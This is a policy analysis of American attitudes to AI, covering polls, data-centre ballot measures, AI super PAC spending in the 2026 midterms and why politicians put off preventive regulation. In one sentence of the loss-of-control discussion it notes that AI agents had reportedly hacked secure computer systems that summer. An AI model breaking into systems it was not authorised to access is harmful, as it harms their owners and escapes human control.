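Democrats and Republicans do differ on whether AI harms society. An autumn poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The March poll asked a different question, so this gap may already have existed then. But by the autumn a Republican president was defending the industry and calling warnings about AI a "hoax", and some of his supporters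 may have adopted his view.

Data centres divide the parties further. Pew asked voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres nearby. Of Democratic voters, 75% disliked such leaders and 5% liked them. Of Republican voters, 44% disliked them, 14% liked them and 42% had no feeling either way. A Republican politician who backs a data centre therefore risks annoying many of her own voters, though many others don't mind.

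### Which part of AI?

"AI" in a poll can mean lost jobs, higher electricity bills, a chatbot that harms a child or a system that escapes human control. Each calls for a different law, but several of the best-known poll questions combine them.

The Times/Siena figure of under 1% covers both AI and data centres. News reports differ on what the exit-poll question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin write that it concerned data centres, CBS refers to "AI data centers", and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* attributes the 56% to "AI and data centers". Whatever the exact wording, the 56% combines voters who object to a building site near their homes with voters who fear losing control of AI. A county council could satisfy the first group by refusing a permit, which would place no new duties on frontier developers.

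The Times and Siena asked more narrowly whether people supported or opposed "the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence". Overall, 61% were opposed and 34% in favour, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026) reported that nearly 80% of voters under 30 were opposed, compared with 53% of those over 65. Among opponents, 56% wanted limits on construction and 38% wanted a complete ban.

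Some advocates argue that opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both people's fear that AI will replace them and their anger about energy prices. The reasons opponents give only partly support him. In the Times/Siena poll, about a third of opponents mentioned water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust of AI. In the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 13% distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% utility costs. Fewer people mentioned electricity bills than the campaigns might suggest, though those worried about local "resources" may have been thinking of power.

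CBS found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. So distrust of AI probably adds to the opposition, but many of these voters would be content with a cleaner and quieter building somewhere else.

In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, including majorities in both parties and at every income level. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 56% said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. On privacy, 63% said AI hurts and 13% said it helps.

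Children's safety is not among the risks that The Pulse of NH lists from the ABC poll, although protecting children was one of the White House's listed priorities for Congress. A parent worried mainly about what a chatbot tells her teenager would have had to express that worry through another answer.

**Loss of control.** Infobae noted that the September Times/Siena poll had no question about AI safety, although researchers and executives were issuing public warnings that same week. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. That is high for such an outcome, but it was the lowest figure for the five risks in the report. The highest was 73%, for AI hacking into secure computer systems, perhaps because AI agents had done that during the summer. The extinction question is a poor measure of concern about loss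 of control, since a person can expect AI to escape human control without expecting everyone to die.

The September poll by AP and the research group NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing "too fast". Of these results, this one comes closest to the proposals to pace AI development. But the 64% includes both people who want time to adjust to a changing job market and people who want to stop dangerous experiments. A retraining programme might satisfy the first group, while the second would want a regulator that can halt a training run. AP also reports that the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but gives no figure.

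Many people expect AI to harm others rather than themselves, which may be why so many are concerned about it but so few vote on it. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. In the Fox News poll, 43% said AI made no difference to their own lives. By contrast, voters who think the economy is doing badly have usually noticed it in their own shopping.

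### Do people in other countries want the same rules?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that AI ranked low on people's list of problems in five countries. The best recent evidence on what people want done about AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each, through the online panels of the survey company Dynata.

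They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Every participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal combined three features:

- It aimed either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation.
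- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, against 44% for those aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, safety must have won roughly six times in ten. The preferences for government over companies, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as strong.

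Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. The average was above the midpoint of 4 in every country, but views on who should regulate and at what level differed between countries.

| Country | Support for regulating AI | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Government | National |
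| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety | No significant preference | International |

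British respondents showed some of the strongest support for regulation and preference for safety. American respondents were not far behind, and Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current US policy, which emphasizes innovation and leaving matters to the market, is the least consistent with what the public wants. People in China and the United States were less supportive of international rules than people elsewhere, perhaps because their countries lead in AI and have more to lose from shared limits. This would make it harder to win public support for a treaty in the two countries whose participation matters most.

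These preferences call for some caution. "People's safety against AI harms" is an appealing phrase, and none of the proposals included a drawback, such as higher taxes or losing ground to a rival country. The experiment covered workplaces, policing and war, and someone who wants limits on police cameras may have no opinion about training frontier models. About 39% of participants failed an attention check, although the check was demanding and the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

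The survey also did not measure how much people care about AI regulation compared with other issues. Respondents chose between two ways of regulating AI, but did not have to weigh regulation against other priorities, such as shortening hospital waiting lists. A British government that ignored the public's preference for safety might not lose votes over it at the next election.

Left-right ideology made no difference to which rules people preferred. Those who saw AI as risky, or expected it to affect them badly, put more weight on safety. Concern could therefore grow across party lines as more people encounter AI at work or lose money in cyberattacks. However, the American polls from the autumn suggest that a party divide can develop.

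In an exploratory comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg looked at respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. This group preferred safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did, but preferred government control over company control more strongly. Most national legislators would belong to this group. If they share its views, they may be more willing than their voters to create a regulator, but also more willing to weaken its safety rules to help innovation.

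## Does industry get its way when voters are not watching?

Companies tend to get their way on issues that few voters follow, according to Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, set out in a 2011 book. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes a line from the book, "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The 2026 US midterms were a rough test of this idea. AI companies and investors spent heavily on candidates, mostly without mentioning AI, while dozens of towns voted directly on data centres.

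### How quiet politics works

Suppose Congress is deciding how developers must test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. Few voters will follow the debate, so a legislator who spends months learning about test methods gains almost nothing at the next election. Officials still need to know what the tests can detect and what they cost, and many of the experts work for the developers. Officials also want those companies to keep investing. So they ask the companies for advice, and lobbyists help settle the definitions and exemptions that decide what the law does in practice. None of this requires bribery, and Morgan and Ibsen point out that the arrangement suits both sides.

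Once voters start following an issue, politicians have a reason to learn about it and to avoid appearing to favor the industry. Companies can still pay for lobbying and advertising, but they have to compete for influence with everyone else who has an opinion on the issue.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why industry often meets little organised opposition. A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million each ($1 billion in total) and be worth $10 to each of 250 million adults ($2.5 billion in total). Although the benefits would exceed the costs, each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will give up a weekend to campaign for $10, especially if they would benefit without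 campaigning. People who fear that AI could kill them have much more at stake, which may be why some of them campaign.

### Quiet politics in a noisier decade

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, revised the theory for a period of populist politics. Populists attack experts and elites, which weakens the advantages that used to get business leaders a private hearing. Business has also become more divided. Large exporters and small domestic firms want different things, and individual companies increasingly lobby for themselves instead of through an association. Governments can play them off against one another. After the 2008 financial crisis, when large British banks realised the government would impose strict reforms, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own.

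Private deals still survived in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government hit foreign banks with punishing taxes but kept its bargains with German car makers, whose factories the economy depended on. Companies can also win when the public is paying attention. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Swiss business leaders helped defeat an inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave. But the same leaders lost a 2013 vote on executive pay, in which 67.9% of voters backed limits. So public attention makes business less likely to be certain of the outcome, but does not guarantee its defeat.

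Culpepper also stresses that voters can influence a government only if it thinks they are watching. By that standard AI was still a fairly quiet issue in April 2026, when few senior congressional staff expected it to be a top concern for voters.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

The AI industry fits the 2021 version of the theory well, because it split before the elections began. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports rapid AI development and a light national framework. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. Public First, a rival network launched some months later, favors stricter safeguards and a larger role for the states. By July 2026 the two had raised over $200 million by their own count, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

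Totals like these are hard to check. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS) reports that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Money held by affiliates may explain part of the gap. Public First includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. As of April, the only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic gave the money on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections, though a gift like this can free other money for campaigns.

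The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They exclude Meta, which set up its own committees for state races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
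| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Public First therefore appears to have spent more than the group that opposes strict rules. This is unexpected under Olson's argument, because the public that might benefit from regulation is large and scattered. But a frontier developer and its chief executive paid for part of the campaign, so people worried about AI did not have to organise all of it themselves, though they did have to rely on a company with its own commercial interest in the rules.

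Most viewers could not have learned about this fight from the ads. By April, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates for Congress in Texas, and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that they ran ads that did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads let a donor help choose who will write AI law without raising the subject of AI with voters.

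OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, which wants light national rules. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a national law can be mandatory and still be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Zac Moffatt, who helps run Leading the Future, said it wanted "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. OpenAI did not immediately respond to that outlet's request for comment.

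Many OpenAI employees objected to the donations, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. He may have changed his mind about regulation or wanted to calm his staff. OpenAI's response to a bill that set strict national rules and left state laws in place would be better evidence of whether the company wants national rules for their own sake or mainly to get rid of state ones.

### The Manhattan primary

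The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. An early ad against him argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million supporting him, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Other estimates put the AI groups' total slightly lower, at $20 million to $21 million. Super PACs of all kinds spent $27 million, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*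 reported that only one House primary on record cost more.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35.01% to 39.04%, in the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, which is the best evidence that AI money can win a race it targets. But the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor of New York and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who spent $10 million on his behalf, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Lasher won by four points, so the attack ads could have decided the race, but so could any of those endorsements. The head of a technology trade group told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's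 strategy a complete success or failure.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring other legislators from sponsoring AI bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". If that worked, legislators would hold back bills they would otherwise have introduced, and election results would not show this.

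The spending also caused a backlash. Bores said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and his defeat mobilised people who want stricter rules. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the group in October. A campaign against one little-known legislator had drawn more attention to AI regulation, which industries normally try to avoid.

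### Did AI money fail in November?

Both networks cut back after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal election filings with independent ratings of how close each race was. It found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future reported $34 million in hand across its network, so it can't have run out of money (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

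Observers Sledge interviewed thought the industry had realised how much voters disliked AI. But that can't fully explain the retreat, because the groups that want stricter rules are closer to public opinion and retreated slightly more. By CNBC's count to 20 October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $26 million on primaries and $8 million on the general election, while the groups that want stricter rules had spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million. Primaries accounted for about 76% of the network's spending and 82% of the other groups'. Those groups may have worried that voters would resent any AI company's money, including Anthropic's.

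A more ordinary explanation is that campaign money has more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and many have never heard of the candidates. Leading the Future considered primaries the better place to build name recognition and shape candidates' views on AI, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarized in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In a safe district, the primary also usually decides who goes to Congress.

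Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of the winners held safe seats. A group can get a high success rate by giving small sums to people who are going to win anyway. Those donations may still be a sensible use of money if they make the winners friendlier to the group, but the success rate doesn't show that the money changed the result of any election.

The claim that industry money failed badly also needs qualifying. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI money.

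The table below shows contested races where one of the AI networks had helped a candidate, in some cases only during the primary.

| Race | Candidate | Network that helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Leading the Future | Lost |
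| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Public First | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Public First | Won |

Democrats won all six races, whichever network had helped them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Republicans his own group had supported in Alabama and Florida lost. Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom Public First had helped in his primary, kept his Nebraska Senate seat against an independent.

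The national swing to the Democrats therefore explains these results better than AI money does. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes "strong national headwinds" that Republicans could not overcome there or in Texas.

AI may have been part of that swing. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says that anger about data centres helped shape key races, and Miller and colleagues report that Democrats in Texas and Ohio used the subject successfully against Republicans. But hardly any voters named AI as their most important issue, so it probably mattered most in close contests and alongside complaints about prices and corruption. The California Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost despite the national swing, after Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules,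 campaigned against him. Knowing whether AI had much to do with his defeat would take a detailed study of his district.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat from the ads, now calls for "federal guardrails". Still, a legislator who accepts help may be more willing to take a lobbyist's call about the wording of a bill. Election filings don't record those calls or who suggested amendments. The midterms are therefore better evidence of how industry fares in public fights than of its influence in private, where Culpepper expects that influence to be strongest.

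### Voters blocked buildings

On 3 November, voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local data centre measures, and in 40 of them they chose the side that limited or opposed data centres (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some, such as large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
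| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Imposed zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Refused rezoning or other steps towards a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Passed non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |

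Only 17 of the 40 measures were full or partial bans, and nine had no legal force, although some headlines described them all as bans. Voters still created 25 new binding limits or requirements in one day. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*.

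The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which had already approved a large data centre. Residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments, though the mayor denied that this was a referendum on data centres, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. Construction had already begun, and the vote decided only the financing, not whether to allow the building, as McCauley (2026) explains in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Perhaps towns object less once a project is under way and they expect to earn money from it.

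Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that residents, rather than officials, started more than half of the November measures. It also relays a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an obvious interest in a high figure. If the figure is even roughly right, these votes are much better evidence than the congressional races that money can fail once voters are paying attention, because party loyalty and other issues had less chance to affect the result.

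### Why it is harder to vote for a testing rule

A company needs permission to build a data centre, so residents can stop one by refusing. It generally needs no permission to train or release a model, so people who want tests before release have to get a new legal duty through the whole legislative process.

The local procedure is also much simpler, because residents can force a vote by petition. Americans have no equivalent way to force a national vote on AI testing. In Coweta County, Georgia, commissioners voted 3–2 to rezone land for a data centre. Residents then collected 11,065 valid signatures, 94 more than they needed, and a judge set a vote for January 2027, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to put each bond measure on the ballot.

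Voters can also understand a local ban without an expert, and anyone driving past can see whether a company has broken it. Checking whether a company adequately tested a model for bioweapons risk requires access to the model and people who know how to use it. Morgan and Ibsen note that technical issues are less likely to become noisy. Parts of the building rules are technical too. Many of the new limits in the Midwest apply above 25 megawatts of electricity demand, and critics question whether that threshold has a clear technical basis, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

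A town can do little about AI itself, because a company it turns away can build its data centres elsewhere and still sell its models to the town's residents. Not every campaigner wants to slow AI down, either. Kristin Wade, who collected signatures in Coweta County, works in technology and thinks data centres are necessary, but wants them on land already zoned for industry.

The industry may still recover some of what it lost. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Existing data centres will probably face less competition, according to The National Law Review, so the bans could make their owners richer. After the election, a group representing data-centre companies published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven voluntary commitments. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, wants Ohio to adopt a statewide framework, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed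 back on data centers* (2026). Its regional director said he hoped to work with communities to remove the bans.

A statewide framework would move the details from local ballots to the state legislature, where lobbyists have more of an advantage and fewer residents are watching. Leading the Future similarly wants Congress, rather than the states, to set AI rules.

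## Why do elected politicians put off protection against future harm?

A member of Congress who never met a lobbyist could still have good electoral reasons to put off a law on AI testing. Electoral myopia is the tendency of voters and politicians to favour visible present benefits over prevention of later harm. Four separate obstacles can produce it:

- The costs come before the benefits. Developers would pay for tests this year, but the attack that the tests prevent might otherwise have come in ten years.
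- Successful prevention is invisible. If the tests work, nothing happens, and the sponsor of the law has no disaster to point to.
- Voters doubt that the promised benefits will arrive, perhaps because they expect officials to bungle the policy.
- A later government can undo the policy before it has done much good.

These obstacles need different remedies. Longer terms of office might help with delayed benefits, for example, but would do nothing to make prevention visible.

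### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters, because governments spend money both before and after them. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) matched federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It looked at changes within each county, so a county that always votes Republican could not distort the findings, and it adjusted for national swings.

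Relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Overall, each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. For spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, the estimated effect on the party's vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

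Spending on preparedness was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error for one cycle runs from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end would repay the money. These figures are averages for past projects, so the next project funded might save less.

Federal spending shifted toward disaster relief, which voters rewarded. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. Electoral incentives may not explain the whole change, because a series of major disasters between 1989 and 1992 also expanded the federal role in relief.

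Healy and Malhotra found little support for the obvious explanation, that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over the previous three years. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though it was clear which president deserved the credit, and they didn't reward bigger projects any more than smaller ones.

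Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to tell whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them.

A law on AI testing gives voters no direct payment. If voters treat AI as they treat floods, a president could gain more politically by compensating the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack than by preventing the attack. The comparison is loose, because floods are familiar and companies, rather than taxpayers, would pay for the testing. But AI attacks are harder to imagine than floods, so voters would probably find their prevention harder to notice.

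Fear of blame could push politicians toward prevention, but those who neglect it can still hope to win back voters by responding well after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but reacted much more strongly to what officials did about it.

Some kinds of prevention do attract support. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a measure every passenger can see. They also describe Project Impact, a late-1990s programme in which the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in counties with the programme than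 elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because FEMA chose the communities, and they may have differed from other places in ways that explain the result.

Disasters can also make people value preparedness, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of that drop is because residents named one concern instead of two, but surely not most of it.

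### What the sponsor of a law can expect to gain

An invented example shows how these incentives work for a single legislator. Suppose a rule would avert a disaster that does 100 units of harm. Sponsoring it costs her 5 units of support, because companies fund her opponent and some voters dislike waiting for new products. Voters give her credit for 10% of the harm she averts, so she gains 10 units if the disaster would otherwise have struck before the next election:

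expected credit = 10 × chance that the disaster would have struck during her term

If the chance of disaster is 10% a year, the chance over a two-year term is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and her expected credit for sponsoring the rule is 1.9 units. She loses support overall, however valuable the rule is to the country. If the chance is 50% a year, the chance over the term is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Her expected credit is then 7.5 units, and she gains support overall.

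| Chance of disaster each year | Share of averted harm that voters credit | Expected credit over two years | Credit minus the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.9 | −3.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 50% | 2% | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 100% | 2% | 2.0 | −3.0 |

She breaks even at a yearly chance of about 29%. With a 10% yearly chance, even a senator with a six-year term would expect only 4.7 units of credit, which is less than the senator would lose.

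Amodei fears that AI agents could cause a disaster within six to twelve months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect events to move much more slowly. If Amodei is right, the common complaint that politicians ignore anything beyond the next election would apply much less, because the harm would come before then.

But a disaster that has been prevented is just as hard for voters to see if it was imminent. In this example, a legislator who sponsors the rule loses support if voters credit less than 5% of the averted harm, even when the disaster was certain. Healy and Malhotra's results on preparedness suggest that the real figure may be close to zero. Evidence that a rule has already prevented harm, such as a published test in which a regulator caught a dangerous model before release, may therefore change a legislator's incentives more than warnings that catastrophe is near.

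The example leaves out the blame a legislator might face after a disaster. She might lose her seat for having opposed the rule, which would give her a reason to support it. But Congress has 535 voting members to share the blame, and voters would have to learn both that the rule could have worked and that she had opposed it. The example also leaves out that some legislators support a policy they believe in even when it hurts their chances of reelection.

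### Impatience or distrust?

Voters may prefer quick benefits because they are impatient, or because they doubt that distant benefits will arrive. Legislators can do little about impatience, but they may be able to design a law that makes its promised benefits more believable.

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) tested this with a survey experiment on 1,067 American adults. Participants read a short brief saying that Social Security, the public pension programme, would run short of money, and that a small tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent much larger ones later. The researchers randomly told participants that the shortage would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

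Delay reduced support by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the trouble was 40 years away rather than 5. Average support was 0.40, so the difference was noticeable but not drastic. Many people in the 40-year group didn't accept the date, and their median guess was that the trouble would begin in 20 years. The delay might therefore have had a larger effect if people had fully believed it.

To find out why delay mattered, the researchers compared people with different levels of trust in government. If impatience were the reason, people should prefer early benefits whether or not they trust politicians. Delay should matter mainly to people with little trust if the reason is fear that a future Congress will spend the pension money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported in a later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, that timing mattered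 only to people who expressed little trust in government. Delay also mattered less to participants who were told that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping."

The published study, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), used two waves of the survey and reached the same conclusion. It attributed much of the preference for early benefits to doubt about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it, and found little evidence of impatience.

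The researchers' evidence against impatience as the explanation is stronger than their evidence for distrust. They could randomise the date of the shortage but not people's trust in government, and trusting people may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. In the first wave, telling people that experts agreed the plan would work raised their confidence by only 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, so this was a weak test of what happens when doubt disappears. A later experiment by other researchers also found only a slight preference for quicker rewards, but it found that political trust made no difference to the effect of delay.

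Still, some evidence suggests that a policy's design can make its promise more believable. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, oversaw the project. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) sets out a general theory in which support for costly public investments depends on the institutions that will carry them out.

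An AI law could use this idea by charging developers a fee that the government may spend only on testing their models. That might reassure people who doubt a regulator would have the money to do its job, though no experiment in this research tested AI rules.

### When governments do invest in the future

Elected governments sometimes accept sacrifices now for later benefits. The American pension reforms of 1977 and 1983 raised taxes and trimmed benefits to build a surplus. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when governments do this. He identifies three obstacles: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting long-term effects, and interest groups that would rather fight over who gets what today.

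*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014), a lecture by a New Zealand professor of public policy, draws three conditions from the book. Governments are most likely to invest for the long term when politicians are fairly safe from electoral defeat, when leaders agree that the policy is likely to work, and when the organised groups that would pay find the bargain attractive enough.

AI policy in the United States only partly meets these conditions. Many members of Congress hold seats that the other party can't win, but the AI super PACs have concentrated their money on primaries, where these members are most vulnerable. Leaders agree that AI carries risks but not on which policy would reduce them. Developers might accept a national testing law more readily if it replaced state laws, but it would then lose the support of people who want states to remain free to act.

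AI is also harder to predict than pensions. Officials can count the workers who will retire in 20 years, but even specialists disagree about what AI models will be able to do in two years. Uncertainty was still a serious obstacle to pension reform. Jacobs titled his chapter on the German reforms of 1989 and 2001 "Constrained by uncertainty".

Politicians can make a long-term policy easier to pass by postponing its costs. Jacobs and Matthews cite the pension cuts of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who scheduled the deepest reductions to begin more than ten years after the laws passed. A legislature could phase in AI rules the same way, but a ten-year delay would be too long if the danger is two years away.

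Boston points out that even a government that accepts the costs cannot bind its successors. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001. An earthquake struck the Puget Sound area the same day, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage there. President Trump likewise revoked President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers. A statute would be harder to undo, because the veto points that obstruct a new law also obstruct its repeal. People who want lasting protection therefore have a reason to seek a law from Congress rather than an order from the White House, even though they are less likely to get one.

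### Can waiting make AI harder to restrain?

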